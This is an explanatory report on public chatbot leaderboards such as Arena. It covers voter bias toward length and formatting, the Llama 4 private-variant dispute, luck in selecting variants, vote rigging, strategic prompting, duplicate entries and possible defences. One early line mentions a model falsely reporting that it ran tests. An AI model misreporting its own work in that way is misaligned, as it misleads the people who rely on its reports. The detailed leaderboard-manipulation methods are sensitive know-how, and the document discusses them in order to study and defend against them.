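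The check does not detect missing warnings. A reply that correctly explains how ibuprofen relieves back pain but omits the danger of taking it with certain tablets contains no false claim. The check also skips opinions and statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's false report that it has run some tests. Because Arena averages over the claims in an answer, a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date. The ranking is also optional, and readers who don't switch it on see one based on votes alone.

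### Checks to run on a set of ratings

The quickest check for a link between length and votes is to count how often the longer answer won, leaving out ties. With 1,000 votes the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a result of 57% would be clear evidence of a link. Repeating the count within each pair of models removes most of the effect of stronger models writing more, and repeating it for each type of question shows where the link is strongest. The same method works for lists, emoji and citations. Evaluators can practise on LMArena's public dataset of about 140,000 conversations, which includes the length and formatting of each answer.

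A blind recheck by specialists helps show whether the longer answers deserved to win. The evaluator draws 100 votes won by the longer answer and 100 won by the shorter, removes the models' names and the formatting, and asks specialists which answer is more accurate. If they agree with the crowd on 75 of the votes for shorter answers but only 55 of the votes for longer ones, the 20-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points and suggests that some answers won because of their length rather than their accuracy. The check can miss a length bias in fields where longer answers are usually more accurate, because specialists will often choose them too.

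In a simpler test, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts recheck 100 votes. With ties excluded, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (kappa = 0.36). This was enough to show that users were not voting at random.

An experiment gives better evidence than either check because the evaluator controls what differs between the answers. To test the effect of formatting, the evaluator can show raters the same words as plain paragraphs and as a bulleted list. To test whether raters notice mistakes, the evaluator can put a wrong dose into each of 50 sound answers and count how often raters still choose the altered version over the original. Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers in this way in *Style Over Substance* to compare crowd raters, experts and AI judges. Length is harder to isolate because adding words usually adds content. *JudgmentBench* had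 raters judge pairs again after reversing which answer was longer, and still could not fully separate a preference for length from a response to quality.

Anyone who adjusts a ranking for style can test whether the adjustment helped by comparing the resulting ranking with an outside measure of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this with about 137,000 votes from the French government's site. For a health chatbot, the outside measure could be the pharmacists' count of missing warnings. If the adjusted ranking matches that count less closely than the original did, the adjustment has probably removed some of the quality the clinic cares about.

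## How developers can gain an advantage in a public ranking

A developer that knows what voters like can tune a model to suit those tastes. It can also enter many versions and publish only the best, or train on the questions that voters ask. Arena has faced complaints about all three practices, which peaked in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models.

### The Llama 4 case

In a launch post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Meta reported an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. On 8 April LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 battles (contests between two models). In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked version to suit human preferences. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models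 show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Voters tend to reward most of these features.

LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released. It ranked about 32nd, behind older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

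Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not warned readers that the result did not apply to the released model, so anyone who chose Maverick for its rating got a different model from the one that was rated. The released version's fall to 32nd place may only reflect a less engaging conversational style, and doesn't show that it was worse at reasoning or programming.

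### Meta's 27 private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critique of Arena. It combines several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to check their interpretations as well as their numbers.

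Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Developers could enter versions of a model under codenames, see their scores, and choose which one to release. Arena published a score only for the released version. To find out which developers were doing this, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company when its answers consistently named that company, a method that will have misattributed some models.

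*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Arena's separate ranking for models that read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small company, had one active variant, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. The count covers the weeks before the Llama 4 launch, which was probably Meta's busiest period. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants then released a model that ranked second.

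Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose which rating to publish can benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher one.

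Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 votes per variant. Some ratings will come out too high and others too low. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve,

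expected gain from luck = standard error × m

where m is the average highest value among that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 will therefore look about 20 points too good, almost three times the gap between the top two models in Arena's text ranking in November 2026. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only another 2.5 points.

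Fresh votes remove this gain, because the winning variant is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the advantage of entering duplicate models, also states that luck in private tests gives no lasting benefit, provided the site leaves the test votes out of the public rating. If the site pools them with the fresh votes, some of the gain remains. With 1,200 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the rating would still be about 7.5 points too high (20 × 1,200/3,200).

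Real variants differ in quality, however. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t points and each measurement has a standard error of s, the variant with the highest measured rating is expected to lead the average variant by m × √(s² + t²) points. A share s²/(s² + t²) of this expected lead is luck, and the rest is a real difference in quality.

| True spread of the 27 variants (t) | Measured lead of the best variant | Luck, which fresh votes remove | Real preference, which lasts |
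|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 9 | 36 |

This explains most of the disagreement over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten of them, but elsewhere in the paper they reported about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the first gain requires a measured spread of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, which used real Arena data and identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 12 to 14 points for this case, depending on how many votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible.

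But Arena's simulation uses identical variants, so it leaves out the lasting gain from picking a variant that voters prefer. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, defends that gain on the grounds that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if "best" means the model that Arena's voters like most. The practice is less fair to a competitor with one entry, which can lose to a developer whose typical variant is worse. The resulting rank is also less useful to buyers than it seems, because the variant may have won votes for its emoji and bullet points.

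Nobody outside Arena and the developers knows how much real variants differ, so the size of the lasting gain is unsettled. The only public measurement in the dispute comes from two versions of Cohere's larger model, and one pair is far too little data to settle the question.

Luck inflates the top scores in a ranking even when no developer tests models privately, because the model in first place is more likely than most to have had a lucky sample. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes a correction that depends on each model's rank. Under its simplifying assumptions, halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many test tasks, because the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The same rule applies to the number of votes.

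### Unequal shares of battles and data

Every battle also gives the developers of the two models a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. With Meta and Anthropic, the two companies received an estimated 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

Arena complained that the study put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The published version of the study gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers disclose less about how they built them. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. But the combined figure is a poor measure of how small laboratories fare, because it includes Meta's Llama and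 Google's Gemma.

Several things produce the unequal shares:

- **More entries.** When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected more than tripled.
- **More frequent selection.** On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles. Reka's highest figure was 3.3%.
- **Hosting.** A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. One whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles.
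- **Removal.** A model that Arena has withdrawn collects nothing.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a website that depends on volunteers, but it gives the leading companies more data they can use to stay ahead.

### Models that disappear

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped or nearly stopped appearing in battles, most of them without notice. Arena had removed 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones. These rates differ modestly, and the lack of notice seems the stronger complaint.

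Removing models can also distort the ratings. Bradley-Terry comparisons between models that were never paired are reliable only if voters ask similar questions over time. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian and was removed in 2023 would keep a rating from a time when very few prompts were in Russian.

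Singh and colleagues tested the effect of removing models by simulating 2,000 battles between four models while the mix of tasks changed. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, including the order of the three that stayed. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that removing a model can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much removals have reordered Arena's. A second simulation showed that ratings become unreliable when removals leave groups of models with few or no opponents in common. The researchers did not show that this had happened in Arena's real data.

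### Training on Arena's data

To measure how much the extra data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also scored each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

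| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. On Arena's scale, that increase equals about 200 points.

Arena correctly objected that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps a model answer Arena's questions, but the size of the gain in real votes is still unknown.

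It is also unclear whether the gain is undeserved. The researchers call it overfitting, meaning that a model has learned the peculiarities of a test, because MMLU scores did not improve. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would not detect an improvement in answering real people's questions. Some of the gain could also come from practice on prompts that recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Practice on questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry" would not help a clinic whose patients rarely ask them.

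### Whether every developer had the same access

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four unreleased Cohere models on the main site, all part of their own experiments. Arena's nine include models that read images, which may explain the difference.

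Arena's reply weakens the charge of favouritism but does not rule it out. Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. A small laboratory could easily have missed the option. How Arena allocated its limited testing capacity is also still unknown.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that Arena's first responses did not address the central point, that a developer could test dozens of variants and hide all but one of the scores. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues went further and called for permanent publication of every score and a limit of, for example, three variants per developer at a time.

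### Arena's rules since April 2026

Arena adopted neither the limit nor the footnote. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private variants but adds several safeguards.

| Complaint | Rule in the 2026 policy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish only their luckiest score | A model tested under a codename has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough fresh votes after release | Arena gives no number for "enough" and does not state whether the earlier votes still count |
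| Developers test many variants in secret | All developers may test several, as far as the system allows | No fixed limit, and no publication of how many they tested or how the others scored |
| The ranked version differs from the released one | A developer that wants a model ranked before general release must confirm in writing that the two are identical; Arena removes the model if they differ | Arena does not explain how it would detect a difference |
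| Private tests crowd out public models | Every battle includes a public model, and at least 20% of battles use only public models | Up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model |
| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Arena still decides which to retire, with no promise of equal treatment for open models |
| Large developers collect more data | Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with more battles for new and leading ones | Developers still receive conversations from their private tests, so more tests bring more data |

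The written confirmation is the strongest of these rules. It would have required Meta to release the experimental Maverick within two weeks or lose its place in the ranking. The preliminary label applies more broadly than the one Arena proposed in 2025, which would have covered only developers that tested more than ten variants at once. But the 2025 proposal specified 2,000 new votes, a number readers could have checked.

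The 20% rule guarantees some direct comparisons between released models, which helps keep the public ratings connected. But because each battle has two answers, it still allows unreleased models to supply up to 40% of all answers on the site. Arena's reweighting of votes corrects the ratings for unequal selection but doesn't change who receives the data.

A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires ranked models to be available worldwide but keeps the main testing rules. A buyer should therefore still ask a developer how many variants it tested and check that the rating is no longer preliminary.

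### Who pays Arena

Arena launched AI Evaluations, the service it sells to the developers it ranks, in September 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported annualised sales of more than $30 million by January 2026, and The Next Web reported $100 million in June. These figures scale up recent sales to a full year, but Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

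Arena has a clear conflict of interest. Its income grows with the number of battles, votes and prompts that customers run, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. A strict limit on testing could therefore reduce that income, and upsetting a large customer would. In 2025 LMArena promised never to sacrifice community trust for commercial success, but the promise alone offers little assurance.

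Arena's openness is better evidence, because it has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, so outsiders can recompute ratings and look for odd votes. Paying customers also receive samples of the votes behind their results. Few companies that evaluate AI systems let outsiders check this much.

Outsiders can mainly check the arithmetic behind the ranking. They cannot see which variants a developer withdrew or how Arena divided its testing capacity. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had removed private battles from the datasets it released, which outsiders would need to measure the advantage of private testing.

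Singh and colleagues did not accuse Arena of selling ranks or altering votes. The practices they criticised began before Arena launched its paid service, so income from that service cannot explain their origin, though it may help to explain why private testing still has no fixed limit. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay honest, since customers would see little value in a ranking they believed was for sale. A reader can reasonably trust how Arena calculates the ratings but still be wary of what it chooses to test and disclose. Publishing the number of private variants behind each ranked model would take little effort and remove much of the doubt.

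### Why developers keep tuning for the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a ranking as a game between developers. Each has a model of a certain underlying quality and can pay for extra training that improves its score on the test and nothing else. Its payoff is

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of the extra training

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4. The weaker developer spends 2 to take the lead, which leaves it with 8 instead of 4. The stronger developer spends a little to retake the lead, and the weaker one spends more. This continues until the weaker developer would have to spend more than the 6 that first place adds. It then stops spending, so the stronger developer no longer needs to spend either, and the contest can start again.

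Chen and colleagues prove that this game has no stable outcome whenever a developer can overtake the model just above it by spending less than the extra reward. In any stable outcome, no developer spends anything on tuning and the ranking follows true quality. The problem is therefore greatest when models are close together and a little tuning can change their order, as at the top of Arena's text ranking.

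Their remedy is for the evaluator to train every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. Further training then improves results very little. They tried this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 steps of common training, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The second figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, so it is a rough guide to the size of the effect.

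The proof assumes that a single number describes each model's quality and that developers know the quality of each other's models. The remedy would be hard to apply to Arena because companies would have to let Arena train their models, and because voters do not set one fixed task. An organiser could instead give models with overlapping rank spreads the same place, which would reduce the reward for a tiny lead, though newspapers and advertisers might still single out the model listed first.

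## How votes, prompts and duplicate models can move a ranking

A model can rise in a ranking without changing if its supporters vote dishonestly, ask the questions it answers best, or enter extra models that it beats more often than its rivals do. These tricks have long been a problem in elections. They also work on rankings like Arena's because the Bradley-Terry formula puts models in much the same order as the Borda count, a method for counting ranked votes.

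### Why the ratings follow the Borda count

In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter ranks below it. The candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's total depends only on how often voters prefer it to each rival, so ranking models by average win rate gives the same order.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry gives the same order as the Borda count if every pair is equally likely to meet. They were studying how developers train chatbots on people's preferences, but the mathematics is the same for a ranking. Hays and colleagues give a version of the proof for a limited number of votes. It starts from the fact that the fitted ratings make each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. If each pair meets s times, then

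wins of A = s × (sum, over every rival X, of the chance that A beats X)

Suppose A has a higher rating than B. Then A is more likely than B to beat any third model, and more likely than not to beat B. Every term in A's sum of win probabilities is therefore larger than the matching term in B's, so A must have won more often. This means that ranking models by rating gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. The proof assumes that every pair meets equally often, which is not true on Arena, so there the two orders match only approximately.

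As a result, A's position depends partly on how B does against C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

### A three-model example

Suppose voters compare each pair of models A, B and C 100 times. B beats A 55 to 45, A beats C 75 to 25, and B beats C 68 to 32. B ranks first with 123 wins, about 7 rating points above A.

| | Wins of A | Wins of B | Wins of C | Leader |
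|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 120 | 123 | 57 | B, by 7 points |
| Five voters who prefer B to C vote for C | 120 | 118 | 62 | A, by 5 points |
| Honest votes, with an identical copy of C added | 195 | 191 | 107 | A, by 8 points |

In the second row, five dishonest votes put A first, although none of them involved A. In the third row, every vote is honest, but the copy of C gives A 75 more wins and B only 68 more, which reverses the order.

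The copy helps A only because the votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single score. If they did fit, B would do better than A against C as well, since B beats A directly. Dishonest votes would change the ranking even if the formula were exactly right.

### Results on 100,000 stored votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested all of these methods on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They took each model in turn, added votes or copies that favoured it, and recomputed the ranking.

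| Method | What they added | Largest gain | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes on random pairs, each cast the way that most helped the chosen model | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 contests in the language in which the model ranked best | 15 places | Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts |
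| Strategic nomination | Ten copies of whichever existing model helped most | 15 places | One model rose from 19th to 4th; typical gains were one to seven places |
| Nomination, then prompting | Both of the above | 45 places | Nine models rose more than ten places |

Small gains took far fewer votes. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, under 2% of the total, and as few as 500 chosen prompts changed some positions. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster of models with slightly higher ratings, so a few extra points could raise them several places. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

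Strategic prompting is hard to call cheating, since every vote can be sincere. A model that becomes popular in Hungary may attract thousands of Hungarian questions without anyone planning it, and this affects the ranking in the same way as deliberate prompting. The skewed prompts may also end up in tests that developers later build from Arena's data.

The largest gains in rank from prompts and copies may be overstated, because Fleisig and colleagues reused existing votes instead of collecting new ones. They considered any language with at least 20 contests. A model can easily do well in 20 contests by luck, and copying those results thousands of times increases the effect of that luck on the ranking. New votes in the same language might be much less favourable. Consistent with this, gains tended to be larger for models whose best language had fewer contests. But luck probably does not explain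 all of the gains, because models still rose up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics, which should produce larger groups.

Ten copies would also increase the number of contests in the dataset by more than a third, since the average model took part in about 3,600 and ten copies of it would add about 36,000. An organiser should notice ten new entries that all perform alike.

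A model's position can depend on which other models are included, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, and found that a family's presence could shift another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some, but not all, of these shifts.

### How the effort grows with the number of votes

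Fleisig and colleagues repeated the tests on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, and found that the same percentage of added votes produced about the same rise. They created the datasets above 100,000 votes by resampling existing votes. The number of added votes needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. They put Arena's text ranking at more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Arena listed 9.2 million votes in November 2026, which would make 2% about 185,000. Some of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are close to the size of the test dataset, so a few thousand votes might be enough there.

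The total number of votes can give false comfort about a new model. When a model has met evenly matched opponents, the effect of a few extra wins is roughly

gain in rating points = 347 × extra wins / votes the model already has

Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third in September 2026 with only 2,906 votes. About 60 extra wins would have raised the score of a model with that many votes by 7 points. Claude Fable 5, with 27,189 votes, would have needed about 550 for the same gain. This is a good reason to treat a new model's rank as provisional.

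### Earlier simulations

An attacker on Arena cannot choose which models appear, so most of the effort is submitting prompts until the target model comes up. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Arena's developers, simulated this using past Arena votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but about 45,000 prompts, because the attacker voted only when the software identified the target model. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. The lowest-ranked model rose four places with 381 votes, since it had few existing votes to outweigh.

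Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking even by voting in contests between other models. The site had more than 190 models, and any one of them appeared in only about 1% of contests. They added 20,000 votes to about 1.7 million stored ones. Voting only in the chosen model's contests raised it by about four places on average, while voting strategically in every contest raised it by about ten. In one test, the chosen model rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new contests.

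These simulations assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, software had to guess the models' names, and the average gain was three to five places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later moved models into or out of the top group with about a fifth fewer changes than Min and colleagues' method needed.

### How well hidden names protect a ranking

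Hiding the models' names stops honest voters from favouring a brand, but it is weak protection against someone determined to identify a model. Models differ in vocabulary and phrasing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that simple software that counted words could identify most of the 22 models tested with more than 95% accuracy, provided the attacker chose the question. A developer can identify its own model even more easily, because it knows far more about how that model writes.

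Identifying a model is harder from ordinary conversations. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on replies from Arena's public data, a quarter of which came from the target model. For most open-weight models, more than 80% of their most confident guesses were right, compared with only 40% to 50% for OpenAI's closed models. Their main results on strategic voting assume perfect identification, so a real attacker would probably gain less. Choosing prompts or adding copies of a model can move a ranking without identifying which model wrote a reply.

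### Copies of a developer's own model

Hays and colleagues studied a simpler trick, in which a developer enters the same model several times. All the copies appear in the public ranking, unlike the private variants that developers test before a release. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, there are 14 entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket because it collects its own votes, so chance affects its score separately.

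A copy is also a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small with many models and votes. They conclude that, in a large enough ranking, another copy benefits any developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning.

To estimate the size of the benefit, they ran simulations that treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as exactly right. In the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller in the text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The top models gained almost nothing in any ranking because they had little room to rise.

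The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so these gains came mostly from luck and would shrink with more votes. More votes do not remove the advantage in the three-model example, because A's better record against C is real.

### Whether anyone has manipulated a live ranking

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using these methods to change Arena's live ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* includes a statement from Arena that it knew of no attempts as of January 2025. All the simulations above used stored or artificial votes to avoid disturbing the real ranking. People online have discussed an anonymous claim of manipulation for betting profits, but its anonymity makes it weak evidence.

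The closest confirmed event to deceptive use of duplicate models is the 2025 experiment with two identical Cohere models on the live site. It shows that duplicates could be entered, but it doesn't show that anyone had used them to deceive.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders cannot see who cast each vote and a careful attacker's votes would look much like anyone else's. People with no AI to sell can also have a motive to manipulate the ranking, because they can bet on it. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* lists a June 2026 bet that paid out according to which model led Arena's ranking. The sums shown were small, about $4,000 at most for any one outcome, but a bettor would only have to change the order of the top two models.

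### Defences against dishonest votes

An evaluator who runs a private comparison can avoid most of these problems by recruiting the voters, assigning the prompts and deciding which models take part, but the questions then no longer come from people using the system for their own purposes. An open site has to make manipulation expensive instead. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking a site with no defences would cost only about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that identifies models.

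Requiring verified accounts raises the cost of an attack because the attacker needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile for each account. Verification may also put off some honest users, or change what people are willing to ask once they are no longer anonymous. A limit on votes per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on normal use, such as the median user's activity, but a limit at the median would restrict half of all honest users, so a higher one seems wiser. Tests to check that voters are human add a small cost to every vote, though AI agents already pass many such tests in online surveys.

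Checks for one-sided voting compare each user's record with other people's votes. If the site flags records that would occur less than 1% of the time among honest users, it will wrongly flag about one honest user in a hundred, so a flag should lead to a review rather than a ban. The check catches crude attackers but misses those who vote according to the public ranking whenever the model they are promoting is absent. Adding random noise to the published ratings makes these attackers easier to catch, but it also makes the ranking less accurate for every reader. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who mixed in some normal votes could reduce the detection rate to 20% and keep more than 85% of the gain.

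Another filter tested discards surprising results, such as any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Strategic voting still raised the chosen model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The stricter filter also seriously distorts honest data. If model C really beats model A in 25 of 100 votes, the filter discards all 25, and A appears to beat C every time.

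### Defences against chosen prompts and extra models

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions cannot dominate the ranking. This works badly when a group is small. With ten equally weighted groups and 100,000 votes, each vote in a group of 100 counts 100 times as much as the average vote, which makes that group an attractive target for manipulation. Setting a minimum size for each group and, as with topics, matching the weights to the intended users would be safer.

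Limiting similar entries is the simplest defence against copies, but the organiser may be unable to tell whether two closed models are the same. Developers also have legitimate reasons to release several similar models. Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance, and that no model be rated higher than one its developer ranked above it. This method does not require the organiser to identify copies.

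Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, which by chance score 1,069 and 1,052. Its best rating is 1,069 if it ranked the luckier copy first, but both copies receive 1,052 if it ranked the other one first. The developer cannot know which copy will be luckier, so on average it gains nothing by entering two. In simulations, the method removed nearly all the benefit of copying and made the ranking more accurate unless the developers' own rankings were very poor.

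This method has two weaknesses. A developer that mainly wants to lead the ranking of open models might dishonestly place its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model could not drag the open one down. A developer could also enter copies of a model one after another, placing each at the top of its list until one did well. Hays and colleagues leave the second problem to future work.

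Harmonic weighting changes the Borda count by giving a candidate 1 point for first place on a voter's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, instead of one point for every rival ranked lower. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Pacific countries that use these rules. Researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

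For AI models, Fleisig and colleagues first order the models by how many rivals each one beats. They then multiply the wins of the model in position r by

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

where β sets the strength of the correction. At zero, every win counts equally. The table shows how far ten added copies could then raise a model, and how much the correction changed the ranking before anyone added copies.

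| β | Average of each model's best gain | Largest gain | Pairs of models still in their original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 places | 14 places | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 places | 10 places | 98.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | 97.3% |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | 92.6% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a weighting strength of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain in rank from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A strength of 0.5 seems at least as good, since it lowers both figures and changes the ranking less when there is no manipulation. Full strength makes the average gain much larger. They tested the weighting only against added copies, so organisers who adopt it would still need separate protection against strategic votes and prompts.

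## Using the public to find faults

In a ranking, thousands of votes outweigh a few careless ones, but one person can be enough to find a fault. If a single user shows that a health chatbot approves ibuprofen for people on blood pressure tablets, the developer should act on the report, even if 999 other users saw nothing wrong and a majority vote would discard it.

A large crowd still helps, but for a different reason. If each person has a probability p of both meeting a fault and recognising it, and they search independently,

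chance that at least one of n people finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 0.5% chance of finding the fault, 100 people have a 39% chance of finding it and 1,000 people have a 99% chance. But if nobody in the crowd takes blood pressure tablets or knows about them, each person's chance is close to zero, and adding more people of the same kind helps very little. The organiser should worry less about whether participants agree than about which users and uses are missing, and should keep enough money to check the reports.

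### Faults that users found on their own

Some of the best-known public searches for faults had no organiser. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the colleague out. Other users tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it, but people used the software in ways the testers had not anticipated.

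In another case, a product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images. After release, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a fault its testers had not been looking for.

Shen and colleagues divide an audit by users into four stages. Someone notices a problem, publicises it, and tests explanations with others, and then the company fixes it. Many audits stop before the fix. Most published cases attracted attention, so they show that users can find problems that testers miss, but not how often they do.

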